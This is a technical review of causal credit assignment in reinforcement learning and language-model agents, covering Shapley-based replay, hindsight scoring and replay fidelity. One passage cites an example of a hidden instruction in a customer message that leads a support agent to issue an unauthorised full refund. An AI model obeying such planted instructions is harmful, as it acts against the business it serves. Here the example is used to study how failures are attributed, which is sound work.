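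Triantafyllou and colleagues also cite Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), who use game theory to separate forward from backward responsibility. Forward responsibility concerns the power to influence an outcome across all the ways events could go, while backward responsibility concerns one course of events that has already happened. The advantage resembles the forward kind, since it measures how much a choice matters before the outcome is known, but a person asking why an episode failed usually wants the backward kind.

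### When an average is enough

An engineer could reasonably reply that the average is what matters when choosing the next patient's treatment. Even after X fails for one patient, the program should choose X for the next, as the advantage correctly indicates. The effect in the individual case would be a bad guide, since acting on it would mean switching to Y.

Oberst and Sontag prove that the counterfactual effects of changing a policy, averaged over the recorded episodes, equal the difference in expected return between the two policies. This holds for any noise model that fits the probabilities, which is why the last column of the table is always 0.4. Data can therefore determine the average effect, while the effect in one episode may depend on an assumption that nobody can test. Many requests for an explanation are about the next episode. Someone who asks why a robot fell, for example, usually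 wants to stop it from falling again, and a well-estimated advantage is better for that than a counterfactual based on a guess.

One limit of this reply is that the averages agree only if the analyst selects episodes without looking at their outcomes. People who investigate failures have already selected by outcome. If an engineer collects 1,000 cases in which X failed, the average advantage of choosing X in those cases is still +0.2, but its average effect is between −1 and 0.

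The other is that some questions concern a single case. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened but for the breach of the standard of care. A high average success rate doesn't establish that. Examining one failure can also improve the policy in a way the existing averages can't. If the patient turns out to be allergic to X, the engineer can add allergies to the state, and the advantage of X for such patients may then be negative. The old average of +0.2 was correct for the information the program had, but it didn't show that this information was incomplete.

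### When the two readings agree

The advantage equals the counterfactual effect when nothing random happens after the step. Q(s,a) is then the return the agent got from that point, and the action value of any alternative is the return it would have got. At step 3 on route A, for example, playing 1 gave a return of 1, and the program's average choice would have given 0.5. The difference of 0.5 is both the advantage and the counterfactual effect against that average. The policy must still vary at the step itself, because an action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero.

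Even in a deterministic environment, the advantage can misstate how much a step mattered. *Skill or Luck?* shows that the luck term disappears in such an environment, but the agent's later choices can still be random, and the advantage averages over them. In the winning episode of the game with three dials, the advantages are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The last dial's advantage is four times the first's, although the agent needed all three dials equally. With the other two dials held at their winning positions, setting any one dial at random would have won half the time, so each dial has a counterfactual effect of 0.5. These equal effects add up to 1.5, which is more than the whole prize, so a method such as the Shapley value has to divide the shared credit.

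The two readings also agree when chance adds the same amount whatever the agent does. Li and colleagues give an example in which a coin flip adds 100 or 0 to the return and the agent's action adds 1 or 0. The coin accounts for almost all the variation in the return, so you can learn very little about the action from the return of a single episode. Even so, choosing 1 instead of 0 raises the return by exactly 1, both on average and in every episode. This holds only if the coin lands the same way whichever action the agent takes. If each action had its own coin, the average effect would still be 1, but the effect in a single episode could be −99, 1 or 101.

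## Credit computed by replaying the episode with changed actions

An executed replay restores a finished episode to a chosen step, changes the action there and lets the agent continue to a new outcome. It still requires an assumption about the noise, but it shows what the agent and the environment do after the change, which the other methods have to estimate. Changing one step at a time isn't enough, because it gives no credit to either of the two redundant keys and gives the lock's three dials more credit in total than the whole prize. Li and colleagues propose counterfactual Shapley credit, which handles both cases by changing many different combinations of steps.

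### How the method divides an outcome

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a group's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the winnings when the members join in a random order.

*The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (Sharma, Li and Jiao, 2022) used this idea to explain a single change in a computer system's output while holding the noise fixed. In its example, a system crashes when its load reaches 0.9, and three inputs that add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the load all switch on. If they switch on in a random order, the 0.9 input triggers the crash unless it comes last, so its share is 2/3. The other two can cause a crash only together, and they get 1/6 each. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) later developed a general theory of causal explanation, which Li and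 colleagues apply to reinforcement learning.

Here the members of the group are the steps of an episode. Let Y be the actual return, Z a set of steps, and Y(Z) the return of a replay in which a baseline policy picks the actions at the steps in Z. Replacing those actions costs

f(Z) = Y − Y(Z)

and the credit for step t is

φₜ = Σ [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] · [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

where T is the number of steps in the episode, |Z| is the number of steps in Z, and the sum covers every set Z that leaves out step t. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the steps in Z come before step t in a random order. The credit is therefore the average extra cost of replacing step t, over all the orders in which an analyst could replace the steps.

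The replay chooses each action as follows:

- At a step in Z, the baseline policy picks the action.
- At any other step, the agent repeats its original action if the replay is in the same state as the original episode was at that step.
- If the replay is in a different state, the agent's policy picks a new action.

Similarly, the replay reuses the original reward and next state whenever both the state and the action match the original episode. Otherwise, the simulator draws new ones. A replay that has left the original path can return to it by chance and resume reusing the recording.

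In the lock with three dials, this gives each dial a credit of 0.292 if the baseline is the agent's own random policy. The credits add up to 0.875, which is the win's value of 1 minus the agent's initial 1/8 chance of winning. The advantages have the same total but are largest for the last dial. With two redundant keys and a baseline that leaves keys behind, each key gets 0.5.

### The two-route example with a fixed coin

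Suppose the uniform policy of the two-route example is its own baseline, and the coin keeps its original result whenever a replay of a route B episode reaches route B. These are the average returns of the replays:

| Steps replaced | Earned win | Lucky win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Step 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steps 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If the analyst replaces only step 1 of the earned win, the agent takes route A in half of the replays, repeats the winning action and wins. In the other half it takes route B, where it wins half the time because the episode contains no coin result to reuse. Replacing step 1 therefore lowers the win rate from 1 to 0.75, a drop of 0.25. If the analyst has already replaced step 3, replacing step 1 as well doesn't lower the win rate any further. The credit for step 1 is the average of these two drops, 0.125. Replacing step 3 lowers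 the win rate by 0.5 if done before replacing step 1 and by 0.25 if done after, so its credit is 0.375.

The same calculation gives all four kinds of episode:

| Episode | Credit for steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| Earned win (A, then 1) | 0.125, 0, 0.375 |
| Loss on route A (A, then 0) | −0.125, 0, −0.375 |
| Lucky win (B, heads) | 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Loss on route B (B, tails) | −0.25, 0, 0 |

Step 2 never gets credit, and step 3 gets none on route B. In the earned win, the choice of route also gets some of the credit, but it gets none under the advantage.

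However, the choice of route gets twice as much credit in the lucky win as in the earned one. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who report that only their method, of those they compare, gives the choice more credit in the earned win. The conflict disappears if the credit on route B is an average over the coin flip, because step 1 then gets (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0 there, less than the 0.125 it gets in the win on route A. But this compares a win on route A with an average episode on route B. Averaging over wins and losses on route A as well would give 0 for both routes, which is the advantage.

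The choice of route would get 0.25 credit in explaining a particular lucky win. CCA gives the same number when its baseline includes the coin. In both cases, the number measures the effect of that choice, not the agent's skill.

Step 3 gets zero credit only if the replay keeps the original coin result. If the coin is flipped at the end, the replay rule as Li and colleagues state it draws a new result whenever the action at step 3 changes. The lucky win then gets credits of 0.1875, 0 and 0.1875, so the pointless last action gets half of the total. Their SkillLuck experiment avoids this because the luck route gives its reward near the start of the episode, long before the last action.

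### Five standards for causal credit

Li and colleagues list four properties that causal credit should have, and add a fifth, efficiency, when they compare methods:

- **Causal admissibility:** an action that did not contribute to the outcome gets no credit.
- **Causal power:** an action that did contribute gets some credit.
- **Causal normality:** of two actions with equal effects, the one whose alternatives were more probable gets more credit.
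- **Causal effect scaling:** with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.
- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the actual return minus the return when the baseline picks every action.

They grade earlier methods on a task called Fork, in which only the first of 100 actions matters and every reward is noisy. A grade of "partly" can mean that a method has a property in principle but not in practice.

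| Method | Admissibility | Power | Normality | Scaling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference credit | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Direct Advantage Estimation | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Quantile credit (QCA), exact | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Quantile credit (QCA), learned | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| RUDDER | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| SECRET | No | No | No | No | Partly |
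| Hindsight credit assignment | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Hindsight-DICE | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| CCA | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| COCOA | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Counterfactual Shapley credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues chose the standards and did the grading themselves, and only their own method gets full marks. Some of the grades are also hard to follow. Direct Advantage Estimation gets a "No" for causal power, but in Fork the exact advantage of the right first action is clearly positive. The grade makes more sense in the two-route example, where the choice of route has an advantage of 0 even though it can change the result.

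The "Yes" for causal power is also too strong. For example, suppose an agent wins a two-step game by playing the same action twice. The agent always plays 1, and the baseline always plays 0. Replacing either action alone turns the win into a loss, so both actions contributed. But replacing the other action as well restores the win. Replacing a step therefore lowers the score by 1 when the analyst replaces it first and raises it by 1 when the analyst replaces it second, so each step's credit is 0.

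In their proof of causal power, Li and colleagues note that at least one term in the sum isn't zero, but they overlook that positive and negative terms can cancel. No small repair would help in this game. The two steps have identical effects, and efficiency requires their credits to add up to 0 because the baseline wins too, so any method that treats identical steps alike must give both of them 0. A credit of zero can therefore mean either that a step had no effect or that its effects cancelled, and an analyst has to look at the individual replays to find out which.

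### The baseline changes the explanation

The method's use as an explanation is clearest in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Li and colleagues took one optimal 13-step episode and computed credit for its steps against two baselines, using 4,096 sampled sets of steps.

When the baseline acts at random, nearly every step gets the same credit, because one wrong step would usually have made the episode fail. Credit gradually falls after the agent opens the door, because a random agent is then increasingly likely to reach the goal by chance.

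The other baseline always heads for the goal by the shortest path, ignoring walls. It would have taken the same actions as the agent once through the door, so those steps get almost no credit. The remaining credit is split equally among picking up the key, unlocking the door and the first-room moves that the baseline would not have made.

Under both baselines, picking up the key gets about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later. An eligibility trace would have given picking up the key less credit only because it came earlier.

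Both results are reasonable answers to different questions. Comparison with the random baseline shows why this agent succeeded when one with no skill would have failed, and the reason is that it did everything right. Comparison with the navigation baseline shows what the agent could do beyond walking towards the goal, which is probably more useful to someone who wants to understand the episode.

In training, Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the baseline. This is a poor choice for explaining a deterministic agent, because the baseline would replace each action with itself. In a deterministic environment, all the credits would then be 0, as the advantages are. Li and colleagues also mention a fixed reference policy as an alternative. An engineer could use the previous version of an agent as the reference to find the steps where a new version did better or worse.

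### Estimating the credit and learning from it

An episode with 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of steps, far too many to replay. Li and colleagues therefore replay a random sample and use each replay to update the estimates for all the steps at once. They add the cost f(Z) to the estimates for the steps that the replay replaced and subtract it from the others, with weights chosen so that the estimates are correct on average.

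Individual estimates can be very far off. Suppose an analyst applies the basic version of this estimator to the earned win with a single replay, which replaces only step 3 and loses. The estimated credits are −1.24, −1.24 and 2.47, but the exact values are 0.125, 0 and 0.375. Such errors average out over many episodes, so one replay per episode can be enough for training. Explaining a single episode takes many more replays, which is presumably why the DoorKey analysis used thousands.

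A replay can also stop early and use a learned value function to estimate the rest of the return. This makes the estimates less noisy, but errors in the value function affect the credit.

The main learning experiment used SkillLuck with 100 steps. Li and colleagues trained agents with PPO on the counterfactual credits and made them practise more often on parts of episodes with large credits. They ran each method 50 times at each noise level. A run succeeded if the agent picked the best action with probability above 0.9 at every step that mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

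Without added noise, several earlier methods matched or beat the counterfactual method. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both routes end in states that look the same. Li and colleagues then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over 100 steps, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the reward for winning is only 1. With this noise, the counterfactual method did better than all the others, and ordinary PPO and REINFORCE failed.

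Li and colleagues attribute this success to subtracting one return from the other, which cancels the noise that an episode and its replay share. They acknowledge that the benefit shrinks when a replay leaves the original path, because the simulator then draws new noise. In Fork, where rewards are even noisier, their method succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

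These results are impressive for learning in noisy tasks where few actions matter, but there was no clear benefit without noise, so accurate causal credit isn't always necessary for learning.

Replays also require extra computation. With one replay per episode, the agent took twice as many steps per episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes. On a harder task, the Combinatorial Lock, which required up to 25 correct actions in a row, the method used 16 replays per episode. It needed fewer episodes than competing methods but didn't save simulation overall. It also got worse on the longest locks, because a replay with random replacements almost never preserves the whole correct sequence. Most replays then earn no reward, which makes the estimates noisy. This kind of explanation is therefore difficult for long runs in which every step matters, and so far Li and colleagues have tested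 it only on small artificial tasks.

### Resampling the steps of a language-model agent

The state of a language-model agent normally includes the whole conversation so far. Once a replay changes a message, the agent can never return to exactly the original state, so the model has to write every later step again. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the model rewrite these steps and measures how the change affects the probability of failure.

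The basic operation keeps the steps before step k, has the same model write step k again, and lets the agent continue to the end. Repeating this many times gives a failure rate, which Shah compares with the original result. The baseline is thus the agent's own policy. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model.

In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harm happens when the agent issues the refund, but by then it has already decided to. If the agent regenerates that step, it will probably issue the refund again, but if it regenerates the decision, it may refuse.

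Credit for earlier steps is harder to interpret because resampling one of them also resamples everything that follows. In the two-route loss on route A, resampling any of the three steps lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.5. Step 2 seems to matter as much as step 3 only because resampling it gives the agent another try at step 3.

Shah solves this by picking the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, trying again no longer rescues the run. The rule correctly picks step 3 in this loss, and it picks the decision in the refund example.

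One weakness of the rule is that its result can depend on how many times the analyst reruns the agent. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake early on but still has a 2% chance of recovering at a late step. In 20 reruns from the late step, the agent will probably fail every time, and the rule will select an earlier step. In 1,000 reruns, the agent will recover about 20 times, which is enough for the rule to select the late step instead. The rule would be better if it required a minimum effect size as well as statistical confidence.

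Resampling can also miss mistakes that an agent makes consistently. If the support agent obeys the hidden instruction 99% of the time, resampling its decision hardly changes the failure rate. An analyst would have to delete the instruction or force a refusal to show that the decision mattered.

Chance in the environment can also make the rule pick the wrong step. In a loss on route B, resampling the pointless step 3 with a new coin toss would turn half of the runs into wins, so the rule would identify step 3 as the cause. With the coin fixed at tails, only resampling step 1 would help, and the rule would correctly identify that step. Shah's demonstrations avoid this error by using simulated tools with reproducible results, but many real tools would be less consistent.

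### When two steps cause a failure together

Picking a single step can't describe a failure that requires two mistakes. Shah tested this with an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total to explain is 0.91, which implies that each of those two steps goes wrong 30% of the time and the process fails 9% of the time.

Resampling the earlier step also resamples the later one, which lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the later step lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total. Choosing the latest step with a clear effect would single out the later mistake, although both mistakes are equally necessary for the failure.

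Shah therefore also computes Shapley values. For each set of steps, the program keeps those steps as they were, resamples the others and measures the failure rate. The exact Shapley value of each faulty step is 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the faulty steps and almost zero for the irrelevant step, and all the estimates added up to 0.909.

In another three-step process, where the middle step decided the outcome, the rule of picking the latest step with a clear effect correctly identified that step. These tests have known answers, which is an advantage over checking whether an explanation sounds plausible. They show that the calculations work on small artificial processes, but they don't include any of the difficulties of replaying a language-model agent with real tools.

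### A yes-or-no score based on repairs

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for steps where a correction would have prevented the failure. For each step of a failed run, a language model sees information about the failure and proposes three small corrections. The step's score is

score = 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise

Replaying the episode with corrected actions can find the consistent mistakes that resampling misses, because the corrections don't come from the agent's usual behaviour. In most of the runs it repaired, only one or two steps scored 1, so the method narrows the search.

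But the score measures whether someone could have fixed the run at a step, which doesn't always mean that the step caused the failure. A correction might insert the right answer at a late step, making up for a much earlier mistake. The score is also the same whether a correction works every time or only once. In the two-route loss on route A, suppose the agent chooses again at step 3 after each correction to step 2. Each attempt has an even chance of winning, so 87.5% of the time at least one of three attempts will succeed and step 2 will get a score of 1, even though it is irrelevant.

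CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four sets of tasks. It executed the corrected runs only for MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, which contributed 201 of the repairs. For the mathematics, web search and medical questions, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, so the other 354 repairs are weak evidence of causation. On MBPP, asking the model to revise its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow, though the revisions made larger changes.

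### Whether a replay reproduces the episode

Even an executed replay can give a wrong answer if it doesn't restore the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot and compared the original run's continuation with runs started from the restored snapshot. A fixed script chose the actions, so a language model's randomness couldn't affect the comparison.

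The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, and the restored programs used the same random seed as the original run. The restored runs still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

A computer's random numbers come in a fixed sequence that depends on the seed. The original run had used some of them before the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record the run's position in the sequence, so the restored programs started from the beginning and got different tool failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 runs matched the original at both failure rates. Rebuilding each state by repeating all the recorded actions from the start worked as well.

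Comparing the replays with one another would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each snapshot five times, and the five copies always agreed because they all made the same error. The final result was also the same in every case, since the script retried each failed tool until it worked. The experiment therefore shows that a replay can differ from the original run without anyone noticing, but it doesn't measure how often such differences change an explanation. Unlike the script, a language model might respond to a failed tool by trying something else, which could change the outcome.

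In AppWorld, restoring the saved files initially had no effect, because the program kept using a copy of the database in memory. The program gave no error message. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp fixed this, all 25 restored copies in a small test matched.

Exact replay may be impossible with some commercial models that run on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model, and the answers differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls gave the same answer when repeated.

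How accurate a replay must be depends on the method. Counterfactual Shapley credit reuses the recorded noise, so its replay must match the original exactly while it stays on the original path. Causal Agent Replay measures failure rates, so its restored runs need only have the same probabilities as the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should measure and report how well their replays meet the relevant standard. They found no earlier method for language-model agents that did so. Shah proposes reporting how often a replay reproduces the agent's actions, but gives no figures.

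In the two-route example, suppose an analyst restores the lucky win just before step 3 and changes the action from 1 to 0, but the restored program uses a different random number and the coin lands tails. The agent loses in all five copies, so the pointless action seems to have been decisive. If the analyst also restores the episode without changing the action, the agent loses again, which shows that the replay is faulty.

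## Tests of credit signals in language-model agents

Language-model agents now work through tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps. GRPO scores each episode against other attempts at the same task and gives every step in it the same credit. If a search agent finds the right page at turn 12 and misreads it at turn 40, both turns get the same negative credit.

GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, which is often badly wrong. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model locate the first error in failed solutions to mathematics problems, and more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. GRPO would discourage all the sound reasoning before them. When every attempt in a group of attempts at the same problem fails, GRPO gives no credit or blame. This happened in more than 80% of groups at the start of training on a set of olympiad-level problems.

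Researchers therefore proposed many ways during 2026 to add a separate score for each step. Some describe these scores in causal terms. For example, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) call theirs a "causal filter" in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

### Scoring actions after the outcome

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, adapts hindsight credit assignment to language models. Instead of training a classifier, it adds the final state of a successful episode to the language model's prompt and measures how probable each of the agent's actions now is. For an action with n tokens, the score is

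p = exp[ (1/cn) Σ log π(token | earlier tokens, state, final state) ]

where c controls how strongly the score reacts to differences in probability. The program divides each score by the average score in the episode and clips extreme values, which gives a weight ρₜ. The credit for step t is then

ρₜ γᵀ⁻ᵗ R

where T is the last step and R is the reward for the episode. HCAPO standardises this credit within the group and adds it to GRPO's score.

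HCAPO divides by the average score as a shortcut. The correct hindsight ratio divides by the action's probability before the outcome was known. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out that HCAPO never computes that probability, so an action can score highly just because it was obvious all along. RELACE scores each action with and without the outcome in the prompt and uses the ratio of the two scores.

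The table shows the difference using the weights for the earned win in the two-route example. The weights apply when each action is one token, the hindsight probabilities are exact, c is 1 and there is no clipping.

| Policy at the irrelevant step 2 | Correct ratio | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks each action half the time | 1, 1, 2 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.5 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.5 |
| Picks the recorded action 99% of the time | 1, 1, 2 | 0.60, 1.19, 1.20 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.5 |

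In the second row, HCAPO gives step 2 almost the same weight as the decisive step 3 because the action there was routine.

Neither method's weights can be used to find the mistake in a failed episode, because R is 0 after a failure, which makes the credit 0 at every step whatever the weights are. RELACE then compares each step's credit with that of other episodes that passed through the same state. In the two-route example, this comparison assigns about −1 to all three steps of the loss on route A, and equal credit to steps 2 and 3 of the earned win. The equal credit need not harm training, because the credit for step 2 averages to zero over many episodes.

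Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra scoring. They consider tasks that either succeed or fail, and in which an action always leads to the same next state. If Φ(s) is the probability that the agent succeeds from state s, the hindsight ratio is

h/π = Φ(s′)/Φ(s)

and the credit for the step is log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s). When success pays 1, failure pays 0 and there is no discounting, Φ is the ordinary value V. GraphHCA's credit is therefore the temporal-difference error on a logarithmic scale.

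The program estimates Φ by first merging identical states from all attempts at a task into one graph. It then sets each state's value to 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. The factor of 0.95 penalises detours, and a minimum value of 0.01 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The program standardises the credit among actions taken in the same state, then adds GRPO's score for the whole episode.

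Using the logarithm gives equal credit to the three dials of the lock. Each correct dial doubles the chance of winning, so with exact probabilities each gets a credit of log 2, or 0.69, whereas the advantages were 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. In the two-route example, the raw credits are 0, 0, 0.69 for the earned win and 0, 0, −3.91 for the loss, where the size of the −3.91 depends on the arbitrary minimum of 0.01. The lucky win also gets 0, 0, 0.69, because the coin violates the assumption that an action always leads to the same next state.

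An agent can also identify its own important steps. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent periodically summarises its work and cites the earlier turns that supplied critical evidence. Cited turns get extra credit in a successful episode, unless failed attempts cite similar turns. Comparing with failed attempts is sensible, but it assumes that turns contribute independently to the result. Minsky already considered this a poor assumption for machines that solve hard problems. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method beat the strongest earlier one by 8.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions.

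### Why better training is weak evidence about causes

HCAPO, GraphHCA and RELACE all report large improvements over GRPO. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. These are the success rates for the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the GRPO result that each paper uses for comparison:

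| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: new method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| RELACE | 83.3% | 97.7% | 75.0% | 82.3% |

The gains on ALFWorld are convincing, although their size depends on the GRPO baseline, which varies by about 10 points between papers. On WebShop, HCAPO's 73.8% beats the GRPO result in its own paper but is slightly below the GRPO results in the other two papers.

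RELACE's ablation shows why such gains are weak evidence about causes. The full method, which applies hindsight weights to both an action's return and the average it is compared with, reached 79.4% success on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When Chakrabarti and Indurthi weighted only the action's return, success peaked at 60.9%, below the 73.8% of GiGPO, a similar method without hindsight. Both versions used the same formula for the weights, so the difference came from how training used them. Chakrabarti and Indurthi state that their scores represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

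A more direct check is to give the credit to random steps and see whether training suffers. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, did this on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests for a shop and a program checks the final state of the database. They trained several versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same recorded episodes. Three versions started from the same advantage for each episode and differed only in how they spread it over the turns. A fourth used only success or failure as its reward. The score below measures how far the agent met the requirements of new tasks.

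| Credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only | 0.484 |
| Same advantage at every turn | 0.563 |
| Advantage on turns that made visible progress | 0.510 |
| Advantage on random turns | 0.513 |

Concentrating the credit made training worse, with no clear difference between crediting turns with visible progress and crediting random turns. This is probably because visible progress is a poor guide to which turns mattered. In 98% of episodes, all visible progress came at a single turn, when the agent finally changed the database. But success took a chain of 5 to 8 tool calls, and in every successful episode, the final change used order and product identifiers that the agent had looked up earlier. The progress signal gave no credit to those lookups, which the agent needed to succeed.

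Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on a second benchmark, BFCL, whose checker examines the system after every turn. They also varied how many turns shared a fixed total of credit. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over all turns. Putting it only on the turns that changed something lowered the rate by 1.7 points, and spreading it over every tool call did not lower the rate.

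Choosing the right steps may still help, since the experiment's 95% interval for the difference between random and progress-based credit on τ²-bench ran from −0.07 to +0.10. The main comparisons also covered only one update of the model, and visible progress is a cruder signal than those RELACE and GraphHCA compute. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, targeted credit did better once the checker revealed about four fifths of the necessary steps. Even so, anyone who claims that a score improves training by finding the important steps should also train with the same amount of credit on random steps.

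### Steps where the choice matters

Zhou and colleagues' tasks needed nearly every step in a chain. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a very different pattern in agents that answer questions by searching for information. They measured how critical a state was by sampling new actions from it and calculating the standard deviation of the final reward. After each new action, the agent always chose its most probable output, so later random choices couldn't affect the result.

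In more than half of the 294 states measured, drawn from 70 questions, changing the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10% of the states, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4, where the maximum is 0.5 for a reward between 0 and 1. Choosing search terms or a web page usually mattered more than reading a result or writing the answer.

These results don't contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, because a step can be necessary without being critical in this sense. If an agent always looks up an order before exchanging it, sampling that step again produces the same lookup, so its criticality is 0. Criticality is also a property of the state rather than the episode, so it has no sign and is the same whether the agent chose well or badly.

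Measuring criticality by replay takes too much computation during training, so CARL uses the entropy of the agent's next action as a substitute. Critical states did have higher entropy. The reported effect size implies that a critical state has higher entropy than an uncritical one about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. That is useful for deciding where to allocate computation, but it would misclassify many steps in a single episode.

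CARL starts extra continuations from high-entropy states and credits each action there with the change in average reward. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 58.4 on average, compared with 57.0 for GRPO, while updating the model on 32 actions per question instead of 81. Starting the continuations from random states gave 56.2. Choosing high-entropy states helped here, probably because the continuations provide new evidence about those states, whereas Zhou and colleagues only redistributed a number they already had.

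### Checking scores against replay in ALFWorld

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, compared step scores directly with executed replays. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct playing ALFWorld, with no further training during the experiment. Zhang chose four steps from each of 43 episodes, restored the episode at each step, and ran the agent on after either the original action or one of four alternatives. The effect of the original action is

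p(original action) − average p(four alternatives)

where p is the share of continuations that succeed. Zhang ran the original action again instead of using its recorded result, because the agent acts randomly and might succeed the next time. The number is therefore an average effect from that point in the episode, not a counterfactual effect.

Each of the 172 steps had five actions. Zhang ran each action 16 times in each of two independent sets, or banks, for a total of 27,520 continuations. If replay measures the effects reliably, the two banks should give similar results.

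They agreed well on the size of the effects (Pearson correlation 0.736) but much less on the order of the steps (Spearman rank correlation 0.330). The high Pearson correlation probably came from a few steps with large effects, with the order of the rest mostly noise. The estimated effect was clearly different from zero at only 3 of the 172 steps. With 16 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so small effects are hard to rank.

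More runs helped with size much more than with order:

| Runs per action in the first bank | Pearson correlation with the second bank | Spearman correlation with the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

The order of steps was more reliable within an episode, which matters more for explaining that episode. The median rank correlation within episodes was 0.600, though Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 episodes because of ties. Among the 150 pairs of steps that neither bank scored as tied, the two banks' orders matched for 103.

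Zhang then tested two kinds of score against replay. One was a hindsight score adapted from HCAPO, and the other was a rating of −1, 0 or 1 that a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each step. For each episode, Zhang correlated the ranking of steps by score with their ranking by replayed effect. The median correlation was 0.114 for Qwen's ratings and 0.019 for the hindsight score.

The judge's correlation is small but statistically clear when compared with random rearrangements of its scores. The hindsight score's correlation is not distinguishable from zero. The test used only three continuations per action, which made the measurements so noisy that even a perfect score would have correlated poorly with them. Zhang also compared each score with one saved random shuffle of itself, and neither was clearly better than its shuffle. Zhang did not test the difference between the judge and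 the hindsight score, so the results don't establish that the judge is better.

A near-zero correlation can coexist with HCAPO's large training gains, since a baseline can change the ranking of steps without changing the average update.

### Whether a score finds the place to intervene

A score that ranks steps poorly might still identify a step where a different action could rescue a failed run. Zhang tested this on 30 failures. For each one, Zhang used the score to pick one of the four steps, the first bank of replays to pick the most successful alternative action at that step, and the second bank to measure how well that action worked. Using separate banks prevents an action that was merely lucky in the first from looking good in the final result.

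The success rate was 8.54 percentage points higher with the new action than with the original action rerun at the same step (interval 0.6 to 20.6). That is 41 extra successes in 480 runs, with 16 runs for each of the 30 failures. This comparison shows that the new action helped. The original failure would have been a misleading baseline because some reruns succeed without any change.

This result doesn't show that the hindsight score chose a good step, because a useful alternative might exist at many steps. Zhang therefore applied the same procedure at randomly chosen steps. The steps chosen by the score did better than the random ones by 3.33 points, or 16 runs in 480, but the interval ran from −2.1 to 13.3, so the advantage could be substantial or nonexistent. The judge's advantage over random steps was similar, at 3.54 points, and also uncertain.

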